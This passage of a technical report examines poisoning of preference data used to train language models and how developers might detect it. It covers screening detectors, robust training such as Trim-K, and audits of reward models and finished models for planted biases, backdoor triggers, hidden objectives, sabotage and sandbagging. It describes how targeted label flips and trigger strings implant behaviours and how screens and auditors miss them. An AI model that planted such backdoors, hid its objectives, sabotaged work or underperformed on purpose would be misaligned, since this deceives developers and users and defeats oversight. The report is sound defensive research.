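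| 1 million pairs, with every topic growing in proportion | 20,000 | 4,601 | 0.46% |

The number of flips stays constant in the second row, while the percentage stays constant in the third. At the same dataset size, the number of flips differs a hundredfold, depending only on what the extra pairs are about. This simple count ignores what a model generalises from one topic to another.

The bound proved by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Suppose the target policy differs from the honest one only on savings. The pairs about cooking and chemistry still balance each other at that target, so adding more of them hardly changes ||g||, and the minimum number of flips stays about the same. Adding honest savings pairs increases ||g|| and therefore raises the minimum.

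A secret word is the extreme case, because no honest pair contains it. The manipulator has no contradicting labels to outnumber and needs only enough examples for the model to learn the connection. Honest examples could still work against him indirectly, by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests in general. Souly's fine-tuning experiments included such refusals, but always in the same number as the manipulated examples. The researchers increased only the number of harmless conversations, so they never tested whether a large number of refusals would override the backdoor.

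Hillel and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for their own result, that the manipulated examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes in unrelated directions and cancels little of their effect. They didn't measure these directions, but their ordinary feedback came from a general dataset, which probably contained little about the invented headlines.

Rando and Tramèr's finding fits less well. Their secret word also appeared in no honest pair, yet the backdoor needed around 5 percent of the data to reach the finished model. The share of manipulated prompts may itself matter in their case, because the developer reuses the prompts in reinforcement learning. If that training runs for a fixed number of steps, a smaller share means the policy trains on the secret word fewer times. This would also fit their finding that smaller amounts were enough when training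 ran longer. They tested only one dataset size, so their results can't show whether the share itself matters.

If the explanation is right, a developer who adds millions of AI labels on other subjects lowers the poison rate but gains little protection. Honest labels on the subject under attack would help more. AI labellers could supply those too, provided they don't use the false labels as examples, as they might in a pipeline like Skywork's.

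The previous section calculated how hard it would be to find 250 manipulated pairs among 26 million. No preference experiment has shown that so few would have any effect at that scale. Hillel's most diluted test had one manipulated example for every 100 ordinary ones, whereas 250 among 26 million is one in 104,000. In pretraining, Souly's largest model learned a backdoor, producing gibberish after a fixed phrase, from about one token in 600,000 (a token is a word or part of one). But that behavior is easy to learn, and each manipulated document was a direct example of it.

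The counts also do not apply to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, when fixed rules supply the rewards, because training then uses no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this point, but it also cites work showing that a manipulator can still interfere if the developer lets untrusted computers generate the answers.

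Researchers could test this explanation directly with few resources by the standards of this field. They would keep the number of manipulated preference pairs fixed and add honest pairs in two runs, on the same topic in the first and on unrelated topics in the second. If the explanation is right, the effect should fade in the first run and persist in the second. If it faded equally in both, the poison rate would matter, and large datasets would be safer than Hillel's results suggest.

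## Screening experiments: finding or blunting false labels before training

If a few hundred false labels can change a narrow behaviour, people who read a sample of the data will probably not see any of them. Software can instead score every pair, and the developer can delete the most suspicious pairs or pass them to a reviewer. She can also change the training so that false labels do less damage, without identifying them.

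### What the scores measure

An outlier detector turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far that embedding lies from the others. This should catch spam and gibberish. But flipping a label doesn't change the text, so a detector that ignores labels gives the pair the same score before and after the flip. It should also miss injected pairs whose wording resembles the rest of the dataset.

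A developer can also screen with a reward model, flagging pairs in which the recorded loser scores higher than the winner. Like Skywork's filter, this should catch obvious flips but miss well-written injected pairs, and it will flag honest labels from people with unusual tastes. If the reward model was trained on the same false labels, its scores may match them, and the screen would then miss those pairs.

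An AI judge evaluates an example by picking the better of two answers or by deciding whether the example is suitable for training. It can catch a factual error that an outlier detector wouldn't. But it usually evaluates one pair of answers at a time, so it will probably miss a pattern spread over many pairs that each look reasonable.

Influence scores estimate whether training on a pair makes the model better or worse at predicting labels from trusted people. They can reveal a harmful pair that looks ordinary, but only if the trusted labels cover its subject. A false label about savings may score close to zero if the trusted set contains nothing about savings. A pair containing a secret word that appears nowhere else may also score close to zero.

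### Detection at a stated false-alarm rate

A detector can catch every false label by flagging the whole dataset, so its detection rate means little without the share of honest pairs it also flags. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) report both figures for BadReward, an attack they designed against text-to-image models.

In the harder version of the attack, the manipulator contributes pairs of images and leaves the labelling to honest annotators. One image looks ordinary to a person, but the reward model represents it as containing something else, such as blood at an accident scene. Annotators choose that image because the other one is worse. The reward model therefore learns to favour blood even though every label is sincere.

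The team set each detector's threshold using honest pairs, so that it would flag either 1 or 5 percent of them. The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random manipulated pair a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| What the detector scored | Method | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
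|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the winning image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Embedding of the winning image | Isolation Forest | 0.42 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two embeddings | Mahalanobis distance | 0.53 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two embeddings | Isolation Forest | 0.39 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward of the winning image | Unusually low score | 0.66 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
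| Gap between the two rewards | Unusually small or reversed gap | 0.67 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, allowing for the data's shape. Isolation Forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the others. Here it scored the manipulated images as more typical than the honest ones.

The reward-based detectors caught at most 8.6 percent of the manipulated pairs at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, even though they used a reward model trained only on clean data, which a developer under attack may not have. The best embedding detector caught 23.8 percent, but Duan and colleagues warn that this result may partly reflect which program made the images, since the manipulated images all came from one program and the honest ones came from 18.

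Having people label the pairs again would not have helped. Three annotators looked at each of 120 manipulated pairs, and their verdicts matched the intended label in 92 percent of cases, so a check for consistent preferences would keep these pairs. The annotators flagged less than 1 percent of the altered images as odd.

Manipulation is easier to hide in images than in text, because people can't see a small change to the pixels but can read every word of an answer. BadReward also requires detailed knowledge of the reward model. For both reasons, its detection rates are a pessimistic estimate of those for text. However, a second annotator would probably approve a well-written injected pair too.

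Low detection rates do little to slow a manipulator. If a screen deletes a share d of his pairs, he has to submit 1/(1 - d) times as many to get the same number into training. He needs 9 percent more pairs when the screen catches 8.6 percent, and 31 percent more when it catches 23.8 percent. The screen would have to catch 90 percent to make him submit ten times as many.

False alarms matter less here than in an audit, because a developer can delete a pair without accusing anyone. A developer with millions of pairs can lose 5 percent of the honest ones without much harm if the losses are spread evenly. But outlier detectors tend to remove pairs that involve rare topics or unusual opinions, and the earlier calculation suggests that the labels protecting a subject under attack are the honest ones on that same subject.

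### Filters on crowdsourced text

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on text, but their data were instructions and responses for supervised fine-tuning, with no preference labels. They mixed 100 examples from a manipulator with 5,040 honest ones about mathematics. The manipulator's examples made the model more likely to repeat questions that other users had contributed.

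One experiment tested three anomaly detectors, each on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, with every detector set to flag 2 percent of the texts. Five of the nine combinations caught none of the manipulated examples. The best, a method called CVDD applied to the responses alone, caught 39 percent.

The method's precision was 37 percent, with about 38 manipulated examples and 65 honest ones flagged. The false-alarm rate was only about 1.3 percent, much better than any result in the BadReward test. This probably reflects a peculiarity of the attack, whose responses contained questions instead of solutions. The same method detected nothing when applied only to the instructions, so a developer would have to know in advance which part to examine.

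An AI judge did worse. It assessed whether each example fitted the task, answered the instruction, was safe and respected privacy. It caught 4.1 percent of the manipulated examples, and its reported precision of 1.7 percent implies that it also flagged roughly 4.6 percent of the honest ones, so it did about as well as picking examples at random. The manipulated examples were competent, relevant and harmless to read, so these criteria gave little basis for rejecting them.

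### Scoring a label by its influence

Better results come from a study of actual text preference pairs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how each training label affects a reward model's performance on a small trusted set. The score for pair i is:

influence(i) = -(g_trusted)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the penalty on pair i, and g_trusted is the gradient of the total penalty on the trusted pairs. H is the Hessian, which describes how the total training penalty curves. Multiplying g_i by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the trained model's parameters would move if pair i had more weight. A positive score means giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

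If someone has reversed a savings label so that it favours Northgate, training the reward model on that label pushes it away from trusted people's verdicts on similar questions. The influence score is therefore positive, even if both answers are well written.

Calculating H exactly is impossible for a large language model, so the team used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and computing the scores then took about a minute and a half. At the same pace, 26 million pairs would take about 2,900 hours, or four months on one machine, but a large developer could divide the work among many machines.

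The researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and reversed some labels to imitate biased annotators. They reversed 6.6 percent of the labels to favour longer answers in one version and 4.2 percent to favour sycophantic answers in the other. The trusted sets contained 2,629 pairs in which a concise answer won and 171 in which a helpful answer won without flattery.

The influence scores had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the outlier and uncertainty measures. Influence scores also caught more reversed labels than AI judges did at the same false-alarm rate. They beat GPT-4o by 5 percentage points for length and 15 for sycophancy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 26 and 12. Showing the judges up to 50 trusted examples didn't improve their results.

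A detector with an AUC of 0.80 can still miss most manipulated pairs when the false-alarm rate is kept low. The best detector in the BadReward test had nearly the same AUC and caught 24 percent of the manipulated pairs at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the scores of honest and reversed labels both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to catching about 32 percent at that rate, and an AUC of 0.71 to about 20 percent. These estimates are rough because real scores may not follow bell curves.

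Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels, without reversing any. People judged that 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores were mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Of the remaining 53 pairs with the most harmful scores, 38 had correct labels and 15 were ties. A developer with limited reviewing time would find three to four times as many bad labels by starting at the top of this ranking than by picking pairs at random. The test can't show how many of those labels, if any, were deliberate.

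The quality of the trusted set matters more than its size. Fifty pairs were enough for good detection, but the method's AUC fell to 0.62 when the trusted pairs came from another dataset, HelpSteer2. Sets built to expose one particular bias also worked better than a general set, so a developer has to suspect a preference for length, or for Northgate, before she can build the set that would reveal it. Like any gold set, the trusted set also has to be labeled honestly.

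This experiment resembles manipulated preference data more closely than the image or fine-tuning studies do. It uses real text, and its false labels all push in one direction, as a coordinated group's labels would. But it has a high poison rate and flips labels by a fixed rule, whereas a manipulator may choose which labels to flip to avoid attention.

### Using features inside the reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for bad labels by examining what a reward model responds to. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

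The reward models were trained on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety. The researchers looked for features that responded very differently to winning and losing answers, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32 of the 16,384. They gave each pair a score that rose when the winner showed the safe features more strongly than the loser did, and fell when it showed the unsafe features more strongly. A low score suggests that the less safe answer won.

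Removing the lowest-scoring 4 percent of pairs and retraining raised the safety score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 92.3 to 94.2 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing random pairs instead gave 93.0 and 94.3. The advantage over random removal was small, from 0.5 to 2.2 points, but it appeared in both models at every level of removal from 2 to 10 percent. Removing more than 4 percent brought no further improvement.

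This is evidence that the features can be used to find labels that damage a reward model. It isn't a detection rate, because the researchers were removing the dataset's existing noise and hadn't planted any false labels.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues did plant false labels. Reversing the 0.5 percent of pairs with the highest scores cut the smaller model's safety score to 83.1, while reversing the same number at random left it at 93.2. A manipulator can therefore use the tool that finds harmful labels to choose the most harmful flips. But reversing a pair also reverses its score, so one of the highest-scoring pairs, once flipped, should fall to the very bottom of the ranking, where the screen would remove it, if the developer computes the scores with a reward model trained on honest labels. Shi and colleagues don't report testing this.

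All 32 features concern safety, so the screen would provide no useful information about a campaign for a bank. A developer could look for features related to financial advice, but she would again have to choose the subject herself.

### Detecting coordination

All of these methods score examples one at a time, so they don't use the strongest sign of a coordinated campaign, that many labels favor the same outcome. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests detectors on coordinated voting, but the voters are AI agents on a committee, so it is only a distant comparison for annotators.

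The study shows that such a test can easily make a detector look better than it is. A crude rule that flagged any episode containing a vote for the colluders' target reached an AUC of 0.99. This was almost inevitable, because an episode counted as successful collusion only if every colluder had voted for the target. When the researchers scored the episodes before the vote and included failed attempts, the rule caught nothing. Under these conditions, the best detector, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, caught 20 percent of 1,000 attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, twice as many as an AI judge.

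A developer screening preference data already has all the votes, so she can use them as well as information from before they were cast. But she doesn't know the attack's target. Flagging every label that favours Northgate would work well if she already suspected Northgate, so a test that gives the detector this information will overstate how well it would perform in practice.

### Trim-K: removing the pairs where a flip matters most

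A developer who can't identify the false labels may still be able to limit their effect. Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K, a robust DPO method that uses the simple log-linear model from the previous section. In that model, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector whose length, s, is at most twice the DPO temperature b. The length is the same whichever answer the annotator marked as better.

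The developer can therefore calculate before training how much flipping each pair's label could matter, without knowing whether anyone has flipped it. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest s, whether their labels are honest or false, and trains on the remaining N - K.

Removing honest labels introduces a bias of its own. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with ordinary DPO on clean data, this bias in the average gradient is at most:

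(K × s* + sum of the K largest values of s) / N ≤ 4bK/N

Here s* is the largest value among the pairs that remain. The simpler limit on the right follows because no s exceeds 2b. Trimming 1 percent of the data gives a bias of at most 0.04b. Flips among the remaining pairs can add as much as K × s*/(N - K), or about 0.02b, for a total of about 0.06b.

In ordinary DPO, where the developer trims nothing, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest values of s, divided by N. With 1 percent of the labels reversed, that is at most 0.02b, a third of the limit for Trim-K. The sum also appears in the formula above, so this version of the Trim-K guarantee can never be tighter than the limit for ordinary DPO. The proof bounds the damage but doesn't show that trimming reduces it, and the paper says that its bounds don't rank the methods.

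Trimming can still help if the manipulator has concentrated on the removed pairs and if those pairs pull the model in much the same direction as the rest, so that losing them does little harm. The team tested this on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30 percent of the labels reversed, which is a stress test and not an estimate of what happens in practice. The table gives each trained model's distance from a model trained on clean data (lower is better), measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence over 100 candidate answers to each prompt.

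| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the pairs with the largest s | Flips chosen to reach a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with an extra penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for changes in the population of raters | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

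Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. When the attacker instead chose flips to reach a target policy, Trim-K did slightly worse than no defence, because it removed only 42 percent of the flipped pairs. The rest stayed in the data, with fewer unflipped pairs to offset them.

Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model helped much more in the targeted case. With that penalty in place, trimming reduced the distance by a further 9 percent. WDPO did even better, although it wasn't designed to stop manipulation. Its distance stayed near 0.1 in every test, including one on clean data, so the developer accepts about the same distance whether or not anyone attacks.

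The correction for random noise can increase the harm from deliberate manipulation because it assumes that every label had the same chance of being reversed. It gave the best result in the table when that was true, but when the attacker chose the flips, it moved the model almost four times as far from the clean one as ordinary DPO did. Duan and colleagues raise a related objection to robust training in general, arguing that a penalty can weaken the signal from manipulated pairs but training will still follow that signal's direction.

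### Guessing the number of flips

The guarantee for Trim-K holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, but setting K too high discards honest data. With K at 48,000 and no false labels, trimming moved the model 0.018 from the clean one.

Yang and colleagues also fixed an attack at 20 percent of 6,000 pairs and varied K from zero to 32 percent on three datasets. Plain Trim-K generally got worse as K rose. With the penalty, results improved slightly or barely changed, and they were better than ordinary DPO at every K. The researchers then chose K by comparing each trained model with one trained on clean labels. The chosen K was as large as the true number of flips in only 15 of 36 cases. A developer couldn't make this comparison, because she would need the clean labels she is trying to recover.

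Smaller attacks are a greater problem for the method. When the attacker reversed 5 percent of the labels, ordinary DPO ended up 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean model, depending on the dataset. Trim-K with the penalty ended up 0.024 to 0.039 away, so the defence changed the model more than the attack did. However, this measure averages over many prompts and could miss a large change on one topic.

An audit could give the developer only a loose upper limit for K. After the 300 clean reviews in the earlier example, she would still have to remove 1 percent of the data, or 260,000 of 26 million pairs. If someone had planted 250 false labels, she would discard about 1,000 pairs for every false label and might still leave the false labels in the data.

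All of these experiments used log-linear models except a preliminary one, which used a very small neural network on top of fixed embeddings. In that experiment too, plain trimming did worse than ordinary DPO against a targeted attack on 30 percent of the labels, and trimming with the penalty did better. The proofs don't cover full language models, where the developer would have to keep recalculating s during training.

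### Removing the incentive to exaggerate

Another approach is to combine people's feedback using a rule that economists call strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting. The following example is simplified and is not a published training method.

Suppose five annotators rate from 0 to 10 how readily a model should recommend a specific bank. Their true views are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, which average 3.6. If the last annotator exaggerates his answer to 10, the average rises to 4.4, closer to what he wants. The median, or middle answer, is 3 in both cases, and no other answer from him would change it. In groups where one annotator can move the median by misreporting, he can only move it away from his true view.

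This protection reduces accuracy because the median doesn't reflect how far the other answers lie from the middle. If three people answer 2 and two answer 10, the median is 2 and the average is 5.2. The sum of squared distances from everyone's answers, a measure of how badly a result serves the group, is 67 percent higher for the median than for the average, even though everyone was honest.

Preference labels don't record such views directly. A developer would first have to estimate each annotator's preferences from many pairs and then combine the estimates, and she would have little data on people who contribute only a few labels. The median also limits the influence of each account rather than each person, so a manipulator who controls three of the five accounts can set it wherever he likes.

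## Audit experiments: finding the effect in the reward model or the trained model

A developer who has trained on false labels can still test the model for their effects. Many labels that each pass as a matter of taste can add up to one consistent change, such as a preference for the bank Northgate. A tester can measure that preference by writing pairs of answers that are identical except for the bank's name and having the reward model score both.

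Suppose a reward model trained on unmanipulated feedback would score the Northgate version higher in half of these pairs, and the manipulated model scores it higher in 73 percent. By the NIST formula used earlier for accounts and topics, about 46 pairs are enough to tell the two models apart, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 5 percent risk of a miss. No one has to judge the pairs, and the number needed is the same whether the developer trained on 10,000 labels or 26 million. The earlier random audit needed about 310,000 reviews to find one of 250 manipulated pairs among 26 million. Those 250 pairs may be too few to affect the scores, in which case this test would miss them, but missing them would do no harm.

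The tester could also test 1,000 bank names without suspecting any particular one. With about 130 pairs per name, she would wrongly flag a name only once in 10,000 tests. But she still has to think of testing banks, and a reward model that nobody has manipulated may score a famous bank higher simply because people prefer it.

A backdoor removes most of this advantage because the effect appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. Llama 2, a common model in these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A tester could try each token alone, but there are more than 10²² five-token sequences. Ordinary prompts will almost never contain the trigger, so she is again looking for something very rare. A backdoor tied to a topic is easier to find than one tied to a secret word, because she may guess that someone would want to influence advice on savings.

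### Paired answers that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features in this way: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Unlike swapping one bank's name for another, adding jargon means rewriting the answer, which may change other things too. The team therefore had a language model rewrite each answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other, since both would carry any side effects of rewriting.

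The team tested four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, and three commercial language models acting as judges. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. On average across the features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations.

That figure is less alarming than it looks, because on a question that splits people 73 to 27, one honest person would disagree with the majority of three others about 35 percent of the time. The results for single features are more informative. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, which is worse than chance. The commercial judges preferred the more flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The reward models also strongly favoured lists, but so did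 people, and the two disagreed on only about 15 percent of those pairs. A strong preference in a reward model is therefore not necessarily a fault, so the tester needs human judgements for comparison.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. Where only one answer used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. An auditor would need about 1,400 such pairs to distinguish that rate from an even split, yet jargon was among the features on which the finished reward models differed most from people. Training had apparently turned a slight preference in the labels into a much stronger one in the scores. The study is good evidence that paired answers can expose a learned bias, but it wasn't a blind search for manipulation, since the researchers chose the five features themselves and, as far as anyone knows, nobody had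 planted the biases.

The team also found a partial repair, which was to train the reward models further on new pairs in which the original winning response beat a losing response rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with almost no change in general quality on RewardBench. But disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the reward models already favoured agreement less than people did. A developer might be able to weaken a preference for Northgate in the same way without finding the labels that caused it, but she would have to test the model again.

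### Training a network to find the exploits

A tester who compares paired answers has to choose which features to test. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead trained a language model to look for weaknesses. This model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. A low estimate reduces the Hacker's reward, so the Hacker learns less obvious exploits, and the researchers then train the Auditor on those.

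The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. For genuine answers, the team used the recorded winners in the preference dataset, after checking them against a measure of correctness for the task. For exploits, they picked Hacker answers with a high value of:

S = (1 - C) × G

G is how much the Hacker's answer outscores the recorded winner, divided by the score gap between the winner and the loser. C compares two directions inside the reward model, from the loser to the winner and from the loser to the Hacker's answer, and is close to 1 when they point the same way. A high S therefore identifies answers that outscore the winner by moving in a different direction from the loser.

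When the developer later trains the real policy, she multiplies each reward by the Auditor's estimate, raised to a power that sets how strict the penalty is. In a test on high-scoring answers, the estimate averaged 0.89 for 500 genuine answers and 0.21 for 500 exploits. With a power of 2, a reward of 10 would shrink to 7.9 at an estimate of 0.89 and to 0.4 at an estimate of 0.21. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1 to 67.6 percent, while the rate with the Auditor ended at 36.4 percent.

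The Auditor misclassified 4.4 to 6.8 percent of genuine answers and 5.2 to 8.6 percent of exploits, depending on the task. The paper also reports an average AUC of 0.82. Error rates this low imply an AUC of at least 0.85 in each task, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same test. The low error rates probably come from the easier one.

A more basic weakness for manipulated feedback is that the method may miss failures caused by the preference data itself, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. If someone has planted pairs in which praise for Northgate wins, the Auditor's examples of genuine answers include that praise, and the direction from losing to winning answers comes from the same false labels. The correctness check might remove factual errors, but no similar check exists for which bank suits a particular person. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals,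 and an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit may be of little use on another. When the researchers tested transfer between cheating on programming tests and either sycophancy or length, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

### Blind audits of a finished model

A developer who uses DPO has no separate reward model to test, and users see only the policy. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for blind audits of a policy. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal this. Four human teams who had not been told the model's objective then investigated it, and three identified the objective (described in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

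People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that attempted the same audit many times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs, and a system that ran many agents and pooled their findings succeeded 42 percent of the time. Four independent runs at 13 percent would include at least one success 43 percent of the time, so pooling helped less than one might expect. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and several may have had the same wrong one.

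Searching the training data and using tools that read the model's internal activity were key to winning. In one published example, such a tool led an agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by asking questions. A bank's campaign would produce a similar kind of bias. However, the researchers had also developed the agents on Marks's game, so the success rates may be too high.

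Researchers told another of the agents which behaviour to look for, and it had to build a test that separated models with the behaviour from models without it. It succeeded in 88 percent of runs. The models and tasks differ too much to compare this directly with the 13 percent figure, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that knowing what to test is most of the difficulty.

AuditBench covers a much wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one in each copy. The behaviours include flattery, agreement with users who are wrong, and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which makes 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of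 each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do besides chat with the model | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Dictate the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Read the results of a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
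| Steer the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent wrote its own, these techniques gave no improvement over chat. The tools in the last two rows made results worse, partly because the agent followed false leads from them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

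Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, to 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned theirs from example conversations. Preference pairs are more like example conversations, which suggests that an auditor of manipulated feedback would have a success rate closer to the lower figure. But the hardest group had also received the stronger training against confession, which an annotator who falsifies labels about a bank could not easily add.

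One of the 14 behaviours resembled a backdoor, in that the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered the behaviour. When the agent could have the model write user messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. For one of those versions, training on conversations had applied only to the assistant's turns. A trigger can therefore leave traces that a tester can draw out, at least when it is a recognisable kind of person and not a meaningless string.

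The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. At a 58 percent success rate, about nine of 16 runs would include a right guess, and someone would have to check the 160 guesses to find the right ones. Sheshadri and colleagues say the models are also easier to audit than many real ones would be, because narrow training of this kind leaves concentrated traces. A few hundred false labels among millions of honest ones might leave fainter traces.

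### Telling a manipulated model from a clean one

All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, so the runs could not test for false alarms on clean models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside three that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, using the settings of Anthropic's ordinary pre-release checks. A researcher who normally does those checks then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

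The automated reports alone revealed only one of the three. For the other two, the agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it left them out of its overall summaries, and the average scores hardly moved. If 20 of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average would rise by less than 0.1. An audit after training can therefore hide a rare behaviour, just as a large dataset hides rare labels. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself, which took a few hours.

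Both benign models also behaved oddly at times, and the researcher gave each a real, though less than even, chance of being a saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues note that ordinary production models would have been much easier to tell from the saboteurs. They also did not try to teach the saboteurs to hide. The audit raised no false alarms, but it included only two benign models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

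Auditors did much worse when the planted behaviour looked like an ordinary weakness. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. The team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the benign ones. Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, report that it classified one of the five correctly, or two once it could train the models further. Tossing a coin would average 2.5. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, further training restored the hidden abilities but also improved benign models. Improvement was therefore poor evidence of deceit. A recommendation for Northgate would pose a similar problem, because honest models recommend banks too. The auditor would have to compare how often models recommend Northgate over many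 answers, instead of looking for a single answer that reveals the manipulation.

### The search for a secret word

The most direct test of auditing on manipulated preference labels is a contest based on the annotator attack with the word "SUDO", which Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. The organisers trained five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, each with a different secret string, and manipulated 25 percent of roughly 42,000 preference pairs for each model. Entrants had to find a string that, when added to any question, made a model's answers as harmful as possible. An honestly trained reward model measured the harm.

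Twelve teams submitted valid entries. Each score below is the sum of the average rewards for the five models, so a lower score means more harmful answers.

| Strings added to the questions | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's strings | -20.4 |
| Second-placed team's strings | -29.7 |
| Winning team's strings | -33.4 |
| The organisers' secret strings | -37.7 |

The second-placed entrant recovered one secret string exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. The two best entries used a shortcut to narrow the large search. All five models had started from the same original, and the embeddings of the tokens in each model's secret string had changed more than those of other tokens. The winners compared every token's embedding between models and kept the tokens that stood out in every comparison. For four of the models, this cut the vocabulary from 32,001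 tokens to between 33 and 62. Even 62 tokens allow fewer than a billion five-token strings, which makes a guided search practical.

A developer rarely has several models that differ only in how someone manipulated them. She could create such a comparison by training a second model without a data source she distrusts, but this requires another training run. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) study a comparison of this kind as a game in which auditors must identify which of two nearly indistinguishable models is compromised.

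The entrants also knew that every model contained a backdoor and what it did, and a month before the deadline the organisers revealed that the trigger strings had no spaces and that some were readable English. The manipulated share was 25 percent, five times what Rando and Tramèr had estimated to be enough for a backdoor, and the contest didn't test whether a smaller share would be harder to detect.

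Finding a harmful string does not prove that anyone planted it. For one model, the winners found a string that worked better than the organisers' own and shared no tokens with it. Because safety training is imperfect, a determined search may also find harmful strings in a model where nobody planted one. The contest included no such model, so it gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

### What changes in a routine audit

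These audits took place under conditions that a developer's routine checks would not share:

| Audit | Models with something planted | Clean models | Clean models wrongly flagged | What the auditors knew at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and colleagues | 5 | 0 | Not measurable | Every model had a backdoor, and what it did |
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 0 | Not measurable | The model had a hidden objective |
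| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 0 | Not measurable | Every model had one planted behaviour |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 0 | Some models might be saboteurs |

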